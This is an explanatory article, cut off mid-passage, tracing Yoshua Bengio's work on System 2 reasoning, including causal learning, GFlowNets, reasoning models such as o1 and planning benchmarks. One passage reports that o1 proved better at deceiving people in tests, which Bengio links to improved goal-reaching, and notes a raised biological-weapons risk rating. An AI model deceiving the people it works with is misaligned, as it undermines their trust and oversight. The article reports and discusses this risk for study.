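# Yoshua Bengio on System 2 reasoning and the risks of AI planning

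## 2017–2020: what Bengio said deep learning lacked

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the city's machine learning institute. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In 2019 he argued that deep learning had captured fast intuition but still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, and he began working to add it. When language models that reason at length appeared in 2024, their progress alarmed him. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, and has proposed an AI system that would reason about the world without pursuing goals in it.

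Deep learning trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Engineers give a network an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, compute which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjust them all slightly. They repeat this step, called gradient descent, a huge number of times. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. The right answer is the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the examples. Once trained, the model can write by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

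The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman made them famous. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a friend's face. System 2 is slow, step-by-step thinking, such as doing long division or finding a route through an unfamiliar city. Planning is a form of System 2 thinking that involves choosing a sequence of actions by working out where they lead. A language model can do something similar by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer.

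Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to build game-playing programs and, since 2024, reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. An agent is an AI system that acts to achieve a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Around 2019, Bengio and his colleagues ran experiments to learn how an agent, in this case a small program in a simulated world, could cope when its world changed.

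### The keynote of December 2019

On 11 December 2019 Bengio gave a keynote in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) began by asking whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough. He thought they would not, though he said some people believed it was enough to "just get a bigger brain", as quoted in TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). In his view, deep learning was still far from human-level AI. It needed many more examples than a person does, relied on labels that humans had to supply, and made what his slide called "stupid errors".

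Deep learning's need for many examples and labels is largely a matter of cost, since money can buy more of both. Bengio built his programme on a more serious weakness that is harder to fix with money. Trained systems did badly when the data changed. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the examples a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning the same source with the same frequencies. Researchers often force this assumption to hold by pooling and shuffling their data before setting some aside for testing. Bengio objected that shuffling destroys information about how the world changes, which a learner could have used. He wanted out-of-distribution generalisation, which is good performance on data that differ systematically from the training data.

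A program that labels photographs may work well enough on the assumption that new data will resemble its training data, but an agent's own actions change what it will observe next. Other agents also change its environment, and its location, sensors or goal may change. People cope with such changes partly by recombining things they already understand. One of Bengio's examples was escaping from a car by hitting the window with a headrest. That combination might have zero probability based on anyone's past experience, but a person who knows what headrests and glass are like can still think of it.

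Without the assumption that old and new data share a distribution, something else must link them for what is learned from the old data to reliably hold for the new. Bengio therefore needed to replace the assumption, and he spent most of the keynote on possible replacements.

### Attention and the consciousness prior

Bengio started from attention, a technique he and his colleagues had introduced in machine translation a few years before. In an ordinary network, each unit receives its signals from fixed positions in the layer below, but with attention the source depends on the content. Every available item has a key, a list of numbers that works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. The receiving unit produces a query, another list of numbers. The network compares the query with all the keys, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average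 of the values. If one weight is close to one, the network in effect copies a single item. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can train the selection along with everything else. If the key is passed on with the value, later layers receive an item's name as well as its content, much as a computer program handles named variables.

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had already proposed a use for this kind of selection. A prior is an assumption a learner has before it sees any data. Bengio used "consciousness" to mean only what a person is aware of at a given moment and can report, leaving subjective experience aside. He proposed that an encoder turn the input at time *t* into a very large set of numbers, the unconscious state *h*. Attention then selects a few elements of *h* to form a tiny conscious state *c*, taking into account the previous conscious state. The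 selection is partly random, so that the system can try different interpretations or plans. Like a sentence, *c* involves only a few things but can still express something very likely to be true.

A pile of blocks on a table illustrates why a few variables might be enough for a useful prediction. Nobody can predict the exact position of every falling block, let alone every pixel of a video of the fall, but it is much easier to predict whether the pile will end up on the table or on the floor. If the conscious state holds the right variables, it can support a reliable prediction even when the full details are unpredictable.

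In the revision of December 2019 Bengio tied the scheme to System 2 and to global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience on which a few items at a time pass through a bottleneck and become available to the whole brain. He also gave the assumption a mathematical form, the sparse factor graph. A factor graph writes the joint probability of many variables as a product of factors,

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = (1/Z) · f₁(S₁) · f₂(S₂) · …

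where each factor f depends only on its own subset S of the variables, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every subset is small. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is such a factor, since it links a few variables tightly and ignores the rest. The saving can be large. A full table of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, while a factor that links three of them has eight.

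Bengio pointed out the main gap himself. If training rewards the attention mechanism only for making accurate predictions, it will settle on predictions that are trivially easy and useless. In 2017, and again two years later, he left open what else should train it. The 2017 paper recommends toy experiments but reports none, so the consciousness prior was then a hypothesis about good representations with little evidence of its own.

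### Telling cause from effect by the speed of relearning

Instead of assuming a shared distribution, Bengio proposed that data usually change because of an intervention on a few causes, while the other mechanisms stay the same. Physical actions happen at one place and one time, so they seldom change everything at once. A learner that represents the world's mechanisms separately will then have little to relearn. Planning also needs a causal model, because an agent comparing possible actions has to predict the effects of interventions it may never have seen. It cannot do this just from knowing which things tend to occur together.

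Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, turned the hypothesis into a test for telling cause from effect. Their everyday illustration was rain and open umbrellas. Rain brings out umbrellas, and opening an umbrella does not bring rain. But a record of how often the two occur together fits either story, because one can write the joint probability as P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain) or as P(umbrella) × P(rain | umbrella). The stories come apart when the weather changes. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and then, in a wetter season, on 50%, while people's habits stay the same:

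| Probability | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Rain, given umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A learner that stores the top three rows has to correct only one number, while one that stores the bottom three has to correct all three, even though people's umbrella habits haven't changed.

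The main experiments had the same structure, with a cause A and an effect B that each take ten values. P(A) has 9 free parameters, because its ten probabilities must add up to one. P(B | A) has 9 for each of the ten values of A, or 90, so either way of factorising the joint distribution needs 99 parameters. If an intervention changes only P(A), the correct factorisation, P(A)P(B | A), has 9 parameters to relearn. In the wrong one, P(B)P(A | B), both parts depend on P(A) by Bayes' rule, so up to 99 parameters have to change. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to learn, so the correct model should adapt faster, and the speed of adaptation should reveal which variable is the cause.

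Bengio and colleagues tested this by training both models on plenty of synthetic data in which A caused B, then changing P(A) and letting the models adapt. They did this 10,000 times, with 100 training distributions and 100 altered versions of each. The correct model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because either model can fit the new distribution with enough data.

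They then used the gap in an algorithm to find the direction of causation. The algorithm adjusts a single number γ, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability that A causes B. After each short episode of altered data, it compares how well the two models predicted the examples as they came in. Let Δ be the log-likelihood of the A→B model minus that of the B→A model. The gradient for γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), which is negative when the A→B model has predicted better, so gradient descent increases γ. Starting from even odds, the probability converged to 1 within 500 episodes.

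Bengio and colleagues described their settings as "very simple". The experiments used two variables and synthetic data, and the researchers chose to apply the change to the cause. If they had changed P(B | A) instead, the same counting would give 90 parameters against 99, and most of the signal would be gone. In one further experiment, the learner observed a mixture of A and B and had to learn to separate them. It succeeded, but the mixing was a rotation by a single unknown angle, which is easier to undo than finding the causes in a camera image.

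### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, including Bengio, 2019) built the idea of separate mechanisms into the network itself. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In the usual design, the whole memory can change at every step. Goyal and colleagues divided it into modules, typically six, each with its own parameters. At every step, each module uses attention to query the input, and the modules that match best, say four of the six, read the input and update their state. The others keep their state unchanged. The active modules can then use attention to read from the other modules. The motivating example is two moving balls, which follow separate courses nearly all the time and strongly affect each other only when they collide.

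In the simplest test, the network received a short string of characters, followed by a run of blanks, and had to reproduce the string. After training with 50 blanks, the modular network still copied perfectly with 200. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network, failed badly at that length, and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also got worse. Another test fed in images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. After training on images of 14 by 14 pixels, the best modular network classified 73% correctly at 19 by 19 and 38% at 24 by 24, compared with 54% and 28% for the best of the rivals. Still, 38% is a poor score on digits, and the advantage depended on the settings. With five modules active at a time instead of four, accuracy at 19 by 19 dropped to 43%, below the larger LSTM's 52%.

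The other tests were more like the situations an agent faces. A modular network trained on videos of four bouncing balls predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. In a simulated world where an agent had to fetch a particular object, the modular version handled unfamiliar distracting objects better, though not perfectly. Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in an Atari-playing agent with their modules, and reported much better scores over the whole suite of games, averaged over three trials per game. They said they were not trying to outdo highly tuned competitors. Their results are decent evidence that separate modules help on small tasks whose parts are separate.

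### Marcus's case for symbols

On 23 December 2019, twelve days after the keynote, Bengio debated the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus at Mila. Marcus had long argued that AI needs hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Symbol manipulation applies rules to variables, as in algebra and computer programs.

Soon afterwards, Marcus (2020) made the full case in *The Next Decade in AI*. In one of his examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110, and by Marcus's account adding layers does not help. A line of code that computes f(x) = x works for every number, because x is a variable that can hold any value. Marcus found related failures in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a sentence about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join, it continued with "seventeen".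 It had produced the right kind of word, a number, but had not kept track of the frogs. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's work on causes and modules, but thought "stronger medicine" might be necessary.

Bengio wanted much of what Marcus wanted. One of his keynote slides lists variables, references, and knowledge in small exchangeable pieces as desirable. But he objected to how classical AI had tried to get them. He argued that engineers who write rules by hand cannot keep up with the world, and that such rules handle uncertainty badly. Symbols also need grounding in System 1, because a rule about balls is of little use to a machine that cannot recognise a ball. Reasoning involves searching through possible next steps, which multiply quickly, and Bengio held that the search has to be trained so that something like a Go player's feel for a good move narrows the options. System 2 would thus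 have to be learned and to rest on a good System 1. TechTalks reported that when a member of the keynote audience called this a hybrid approach, Bengio rejected the description.

Much of the disagreement between Bengio and Marcus seems to have been about terminology. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two shared common ground on combining deep learning with other methods but differed over terminology and history. Marcus recalled that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard symbolic technique. Marcus later insisted, against LeCun, that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, and added that Bengio's System 2 project looked suspiciously like an attempt to achieve what symbols were meant to do.

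He had a point, but whatever the label, it was still unclear whether engineers must build in the machinery for handling variables or whether training can produce it. Marcus thought it more likely that something like it has to be built in, but granted that a system might learn it. Bengio bet on training, though his approach also built some of the machinery in, since the keys and values of attention are part of the design and the network doesn't have to discover them.

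Marcus also argued that people should not trust AI in homes, on roads or in hospitals if nobody can predict when it will fail. Bengio's keynote slides present better world models and knowledge-seeking agents as goals for the field, but do not mention safety or what such agents might do. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio did hope for a related benefit, that an agent with a small, sentence-like state could more easily explain itself in words.

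### What scale could replace

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020, later revised), Goyal and Bengio gathered these proposals into one list. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Image networks, for instance, have long had a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goyal and Bengio wanted to add the assumptions that high-level variables play causal roles, that changes in the data come from local interventions, that each dependency involves few variables, and that the same piece of knowledge applies to many instances. They compared Einstein's equation for mass and energy with a formula in which a country's output grows by 5% a year. The growth formula may fit the data well until something about the country changes. They wrote that larger datasets and more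 computing power were "important but insufficient" without further biases.

Goyal and Bengio also described inductive biases as "training data in disguise": more data can make up for a missing bias, and even a good bias may matter less once the dataset is very large. If so, a developer who lacks Bengio's ingredients could keep buying data instead. Goyal and Bengio suspected that the biases which let a system recombine what it knows might be worth exponentially more data, in which case no developer could buy enough. But the experiments with ten-valued variables and bouncing balls could not show how much data those biases would replace in a system trained on a large part of all written text. Nobody had built a single system that used all the biases together, either, and Goyal and Bengio wrote that how to do so remained an open question. Bengio's next attempt at part of it, from 2021, was a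 new kind of network called the GFlowNet.

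## 2021–2025: GFlowNets and learning to sample explanations

Data rarely single out one explanation. A record of rain and umbrellas fits two causal stories, and five variables allow 29,281 causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Bayes' rule gives each explanation h a probability in light of the data D:

P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

The prior P(h) is how plausible the explanation was before seeing the data, and the likelihood P(D | h) is how well it predicts the data. The resulting probabilities form the Bayesian posterior. Scoring a single explanation is often easy, but the sum in the denominator runs over every possible explanation and soon becomes too long for any computer to calculate.

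The traditional way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts with one explanation and makes small random changes, accepting or rejecting each one, so that in the long run it visits explanations in the right proportions. MCMC can take extremely long to move between two groups of good explanations if there are only bad ones between them. Reinforcement learning may find a high-scoring explanation sooner, but it tends to settle on that one and neglect the rest, which can leave the system confident in a wrong explanation.

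Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are neural networks that learn to sample many good answers, each with a probability proportional to its score. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, with drug discovery in mind. The first author was Emmanuel Bengio of McGill University, and Yoshua Bengio was a co-author. The team wanted varied batches of candidate molecules because the computer's score was only a cheap substitute for laboratory tests, and if the top molecule's score was wrong, testing a batch of near-copies would waste money.

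### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. A state is a partly or fully built object, and an action adds a piece to it, such as a block of atoms. Each finished object x has a positive reward R(x), and the aim is to produce it with probability

P(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. An object with twice the reward should come up twice as often.

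The word "flow" comes from an analogy with water in pipes. An amount Z enters at the start, each state passes on everything it receives, and R(x) comes out at each object x. A network that has learned such a flow can sample objects by choosing each action with probability equal to that action's share of the outgoing flow.

Suppose there are three objects, x1, x2 and x3, with rewards 1, 2 and 5, so the total reward Z is 8. The sampler first moves to a or b. From a it can reach x1 or x2, and from b it can reach x2 or x3. If half the flow into x2 comes from a and half from b, the flow through a is 1 + 1 = 2 and the flow through b is 1 + 5 = 6.

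| Step | Flow | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → a | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| start → b | 6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| a → x1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a → x2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b → x2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| b → x3 | 5 | 5/6 | 1 |

A step's forward probability is its share of the flow leaving a state, and its backward probability is its share of the flow arriving at the next state. The sampler produces x1 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and x3 with probability 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8. It can reach x2 by two routes, each with probability 1/8, for a total of 1/4. A reward maximiser would produce x3 every time. Developers can choose a behaviour between proportional sampling and maximisation by raising the rewards to a power. Squaring them here gives 1, 4 and 25, so the sampler would produce x3 five times in six.

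A method that treated each route to an object as a separate object would count x2 twice, because x2 has two routes, and would produce the three objects with probabilities 1/10, 4/10 and 5/10. Molecules can be built in many orders, and Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues showed that this bias can favour larger molecules exponentially.

In a real problem nobody knows the flows or Z in advance. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed learning them from complete routes, or trajectories. On every route from the start to an object x, a correct flow satisfies

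Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities)

Both sides equal the flow along that route. For the route through b to x2, the left side is 8 × 3/4 × 1/6 = 1 and the right side is 2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1. An untrained network that chose evenly at each fork would take this route twice as often as it should, and the left side would be 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2. The training error is the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Gradient descent reduces this error by adjusting the probabilities and an estimate of Z.

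Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the error is zero on every route, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward. In practice some error remains, and *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) analyses how this error relates to mistakes in the final probabilities. The training routes can come from old attempts instead of the current network, provided that every route has some chance of appearing.

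In the original molecule experiment, the reward was a neural network's prediction of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 different core structures among its high-scoring molecules, while an MCMC method called MARS found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's top 1,000 molecules had an average similarity of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are good evidence of variety, but the scores were predictions. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues also noted that real drug design must consider toxicity and whether chemists can make the molecule.

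### Sampling causal graphs

A GFlowNet can sample both molecules and explanations. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network learns to sample from the Bayesian posterior. Z is then the intractable sum in Bayes' rule, which nobody has to compute beforehand. This is a form of amortised inference, since most of the computation happens during training and each later sample needs little. It helps only if good explanations have something in common that the network can learn; otherwise, training is as intractable as the original problem.

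In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) applied GFlowNets to causal graphs, which Bengio had considered essential to planning since 2019. Their network starts with unconnected variables and adds one arrow at a time, and a filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The training rule compares each graph with the same graph plus one arrow, so it only requires calculating how that arrow changes the score.

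Deleu and colleagues listed all 29,281 possible graphs with five variables and calculated the exact posterior over them. They did this for 20 different true graphs, using 100 data points each time. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and longer causal paths closely matched the exact ones. With 20 variables, there are too many graphs to list, but the GFlowNet was competitive with MCMC and other approaches.

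Real data were much harder. The team used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells and compared the results with a graph that earlier researchers had inferred. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the best of six other methods scored 0.548, so no method did much better than guessing. A second dataset had 5,400 measurements and included experiments in which chemicals disturbed particular proteins. The GFlowNet scored 0.700 on it, against 0.665 for an MCMC method and 0.816 for an exact calculation. The improvement fits Bengio's view that interventions reveal causes, but the second dataset was also larger, and the reference graph may be incomplete. Deleu and colleagues say the method may also run into difficulties as datasets grow. A follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), sampled the graph together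 with its numerical parameters.

### Chains of thought as latent variables

In their 2023 essay *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu divided reasoning into knowledge and inference. In Go, for example, the rules (knowledge) fit on a page, but playing at champion level (inference) takes a very large network. They argued that a language model mixes the two, so a network big enough for good inference may learn an overcomplicated model of the world. They wanted a compact world model and a separate, large inference network, which could train on as many questions to the world model as its developers' computing budget allowed. System 2 might then be a way of organising System 1 networks so that their quick answers agree with the world model. Bengio and Hu thought more scale alone was unlikely to make language models reliable.

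Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, tried GFlowNets on language models. Bengio was again a co-author. They treated the chain of thought as a latent variable, an unobserved step between question and answer. Writing c for a chain of thought,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c | question) · P(answer | question, c)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. A chain deserves a high posterior probability if it is a plausible thing to write after the question and makes the right answer likely. A language model can easily score a given chain in this way. Sampling chains in proportion to their scores is hard, because the model writes from left to right and the score depends on an answer that comes at the end. Hu and colleagues therefore used the score as a reward and trained a copy of the model as a GFlowNet. Text has only one possible order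 of construction, so all the backward probabilities are 1.

A small demonstration shows how GFlowNet training differs from maximising reward. When the researchers asked a model for random whole numbers up to 100, it produced some far more often than others. Training with PPO made it give valid numbers but left the bias, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly uniform.

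The main reasoning tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In one, the model classified movie reviews as fact or opinion. It generated ten chains of thought for each review, and the majority answer was taken as its final answer. In the other, it added and subtracted several numbers with a calculator that took only two at a time, so it had to plan the steps. Its training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

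| Test | Examples in the prompt | Supervised training | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 61.3 | 64.3 | – | 71.4 |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 61.8 | 69.1 | – | 81.1 |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 65.8 | 89.7 | – | 87.7 |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 35.5 | 72.1 | 30.6 | 95.2 |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 21.0 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 10.5 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 40.7 |

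On reviews, the GFlowNet's advantage disappeared with 50 labelled examples. The arithmetic results are more impressive, particularly on problems with five numbers, which required a form of out-of-distribution generalisation. The score there was 40.7%, which is still low for a model that can use a calculator. PPO did badly partly because the reward was poor: GPT-J's scores did not reliably separate good reasoning from bad, and PPO found high-scoring text that did not use the calculator properly. Sampling in proportion to reward was more robust to the faulty scores.

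Hu and colleagues also removed the fourth sentence from five-sentence stories and used a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, to write a replacement that connected the beginning to the ending. GPT-4 rated the replacements 3.4 on average after GFlowNet training, compared with 2.7 after supervised training and 2.4 with prompting. Bengio later gave a similar job to the Explainer, a component of his Scientist AI proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the Explainer to chains of thought.

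The method's basic limitation is that somebody has to supply the reward. If the reward comes from a language model that has learned falsehoods, even a perfect sampler will produce explanations that fit them. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their method improved inference but not the model's knowledge, so it did not address hallucination. They also left open how to explore more complicated chains of thought.

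For some kinds of reasoning, it is not even clear what to reward. In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) asked what would lead an AI system to discover interesting theorems rather than just prove those people give it. They hypothesized that the system should aim for compression. A good library of theorems is short, yet many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. Joining a hundred theorems into one long statement gains nothing, because the description is about as long as before. The essay reports no experiments. Bengio still held his 2019 view of what deep learning lacked, contrasting human thoughts, which are intermediate and mostly unspoken, with a language model's words, which went straight to the output.

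### Trajectory balance in larger models

Developers of reasoning models have mostly used reinforcement learning that maximises reward. Researchers have since tried trajectory balance for the same job.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, including Bengio, used trajectory balance's ability to learn from old attempts. Usually, the model writes a batch of answers and is updated before it writes the next. Here, several processors kept writing answers while another trained the model. On grade-school maths problems, with a model of about 1 billion parameters, this was nearly 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only rival with comparable accuracy. It was also 1.5 times faster than a rival built for speed, and 1.8% more accurate. In a test on summaries, though, the share of comparisons the model won dropped from 82% to 67% when training relied less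 on recent attempts. Learning from one score for a whole answer also gives noisy updates, so the team used about 20 answers per question where similar methods use four.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, moved to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and chains of thought of up to about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across six maths benchmarks, the larger model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. But PPO did better on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and both PPO and GRPO did better on the easier AMC. FlowRL also led on three coding benchmarks, and another AI model rated its solutions almost twice as diverse as PPO's.

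Long chains can make training unstable, because the size of an update can grow with the length of the text. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by averaging the log-probabilities over the length. This makes the method less exact, since the ideal probability of an answer then depends on its length as well as its reward. FlowRL also trained an extra network to estimate Z for each question. *GFlowRL* (2026) replaced that network with an estimate from a group of sampled answers, because training the network alongside a frontier-scale model was unstable. *PowerFlow* (2026) also adapts trajectory balance to language models.

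For text, the contrast with reinforcement learning is weaker than the example with x1, x2 and x3 suggests. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Bartoldson and colleagues explain that, with this penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is also a spread of answers, with each answer's original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Trajectory balance aims at the same distribution. Its practical advantages are that it can use older data and seems less likely to end up producing only one kind of solution. The results at 32 billion parameters make it a credible way to train reasoning models, but they do not test Bengio and Hu's larger idea, because none of these systems has a separate world model.

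## 2024–2026: reasoning models and the evidence on planning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. Older language models also wrote a chain of thought when asked, and it often helped. But they had learned to write by predicting existing text, which seldom includes people's false starts and second thoughts. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that reached the right answer.

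Such training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding exercise with tests. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, the program scores the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon an approach that was not working.

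OpenAI published few details of its method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One version of its model, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards only for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although longer chains earned no extra reward.

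Long chains of thought use more computation for each answer. OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily with both more training and more time spent on each problem, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again. Developers can use still more computation by having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

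| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |

Most of the difference between the models came from the new training and the long chains of thought that went with it. Repetition explains little of it, since GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, gained only four points from 64 attempts.

Reasoning models fit Bengio's 2019 view that System 2 could be learned on top of a good System 1, but they did not need most of the components he had wanted to add. DeepSeek's model is a Transformer with no causal graph or separate world model. Its developers got it to produce long, self-correcting reasoning by changing the training, which was enough at least for maths and programming.

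### Bengio's reading of o1

Bengio responded in the *Financial Times* on 19 November 2024 with *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, writing that there was a chance that AI was "on the brink of bridging the gap to human-level reasoning" (Bengio, 2024). He expected better reasoning to help with language models' incoherent answers and their poor ability to plan and achieve long-term goals. He thought scientists would benefit most from more coherent answers, while better planning was essential for building autonomous agents.

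Bengio compared o1 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's neural network learned to estimate how useful a move was likely to be, and the program used this intuition to search sequences of moves efficiently. This is close to the trained search Bengio had described in 2019. However, AlphaGo could only play Go, and it was unclear how to combine this kind of planning with the broad knowledge of a language model. Bengio saw o1 as a step toward doing so.

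Bengio cited the rise in the AIME score from about 13% to 83%, and added that 83% placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. Both scores count only the most common of 64 answers to each problem. OpenAI gave the top-500 ranking for a score of 93%, which o1 reached when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. The error does not weaken his argument much, since o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single answer.

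Much of the article is about risk. In tests, o1 had been better at deceiving people, which Bengio called "a natural consequence of improving goal-reaching skills". He cited no experiment showing that the improved skills caused the deception, and set out the full argument only later. OpenAI had also raised its rating from low to medium for the model's potential to help make biological weapons. Medium was the highest level allowed under the company's own rules, and Bengio said it might have an interest in keeping the rating low. He also thought that competition would tempt companies to cut corners on safety, and that models with better programming and scientific skills could speed up AI research itself. He concluded that regulation had become more urgent.

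Yet Bengio did not think o1 could plan far ahead. He wrote that it struggled with more complex planning tasks, so companies had more work to do before they could build the autonomous agents they wanted. In a talk the following year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he thought reasoning models had "opened the door" to much more growth in capability. In his September 2025 slides, he still ranked planning behind reasoning.

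### Blocks with unfamiliar names

The article gave no figures on planning, but two months earlier three researchers at Arizona State University had published some. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview on PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had designed for language models. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time, into a given pattern. The model receives the rules, the starting position and the target, and must write out every move. A program then checks each move, so a plan that sounds sensible but breaks a rule counts as a failure.

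The team also disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and relations. One version used misleading names, so that the model read about attacking and feasting instead of picking up and stacking. Another used random strings of letters. The table shows how often o1-preview found a correct plan.

| Problems | Correct plans (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld | 97.8 |
| Misleading names | 52.8 |
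| Random names | 37.3 |
| Ordinary names, at least 20 moves needed | 23.6 |

The best of the ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% with misleading names. So o1-preview was far better than earlier models. But changing the names does not change the logic of a problem, and a planner that worked only from the stated rules would do equally well on all three versions. The decline from 98% to 37% suggests that o1-preview relied heavily on having seen similar problems in familiar words. Bengio's 2019 keynote had centred on this kind of weakness in out-of-distribution generalisation.

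Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems that had no solution. It recognised 27 as impossible, and for 54 it wrote a full plan anyway. An ordinary planning program, Fast Downward, solved all the solvable problems in a fraction of a second each. Bengio's cautious judgement of o1's planning was well supported at the time.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the models' scores, though by less than in earlier studies.

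### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, has long held that language models are the wrong basis for planning, however much developers train them. His alternative is in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which has its own version of the two systems. In "Mode 1", an agent reacts directly to what it perceives. In "Mode 2", it uses a world model f to predict how each possible action a would change the current state s:

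s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), …

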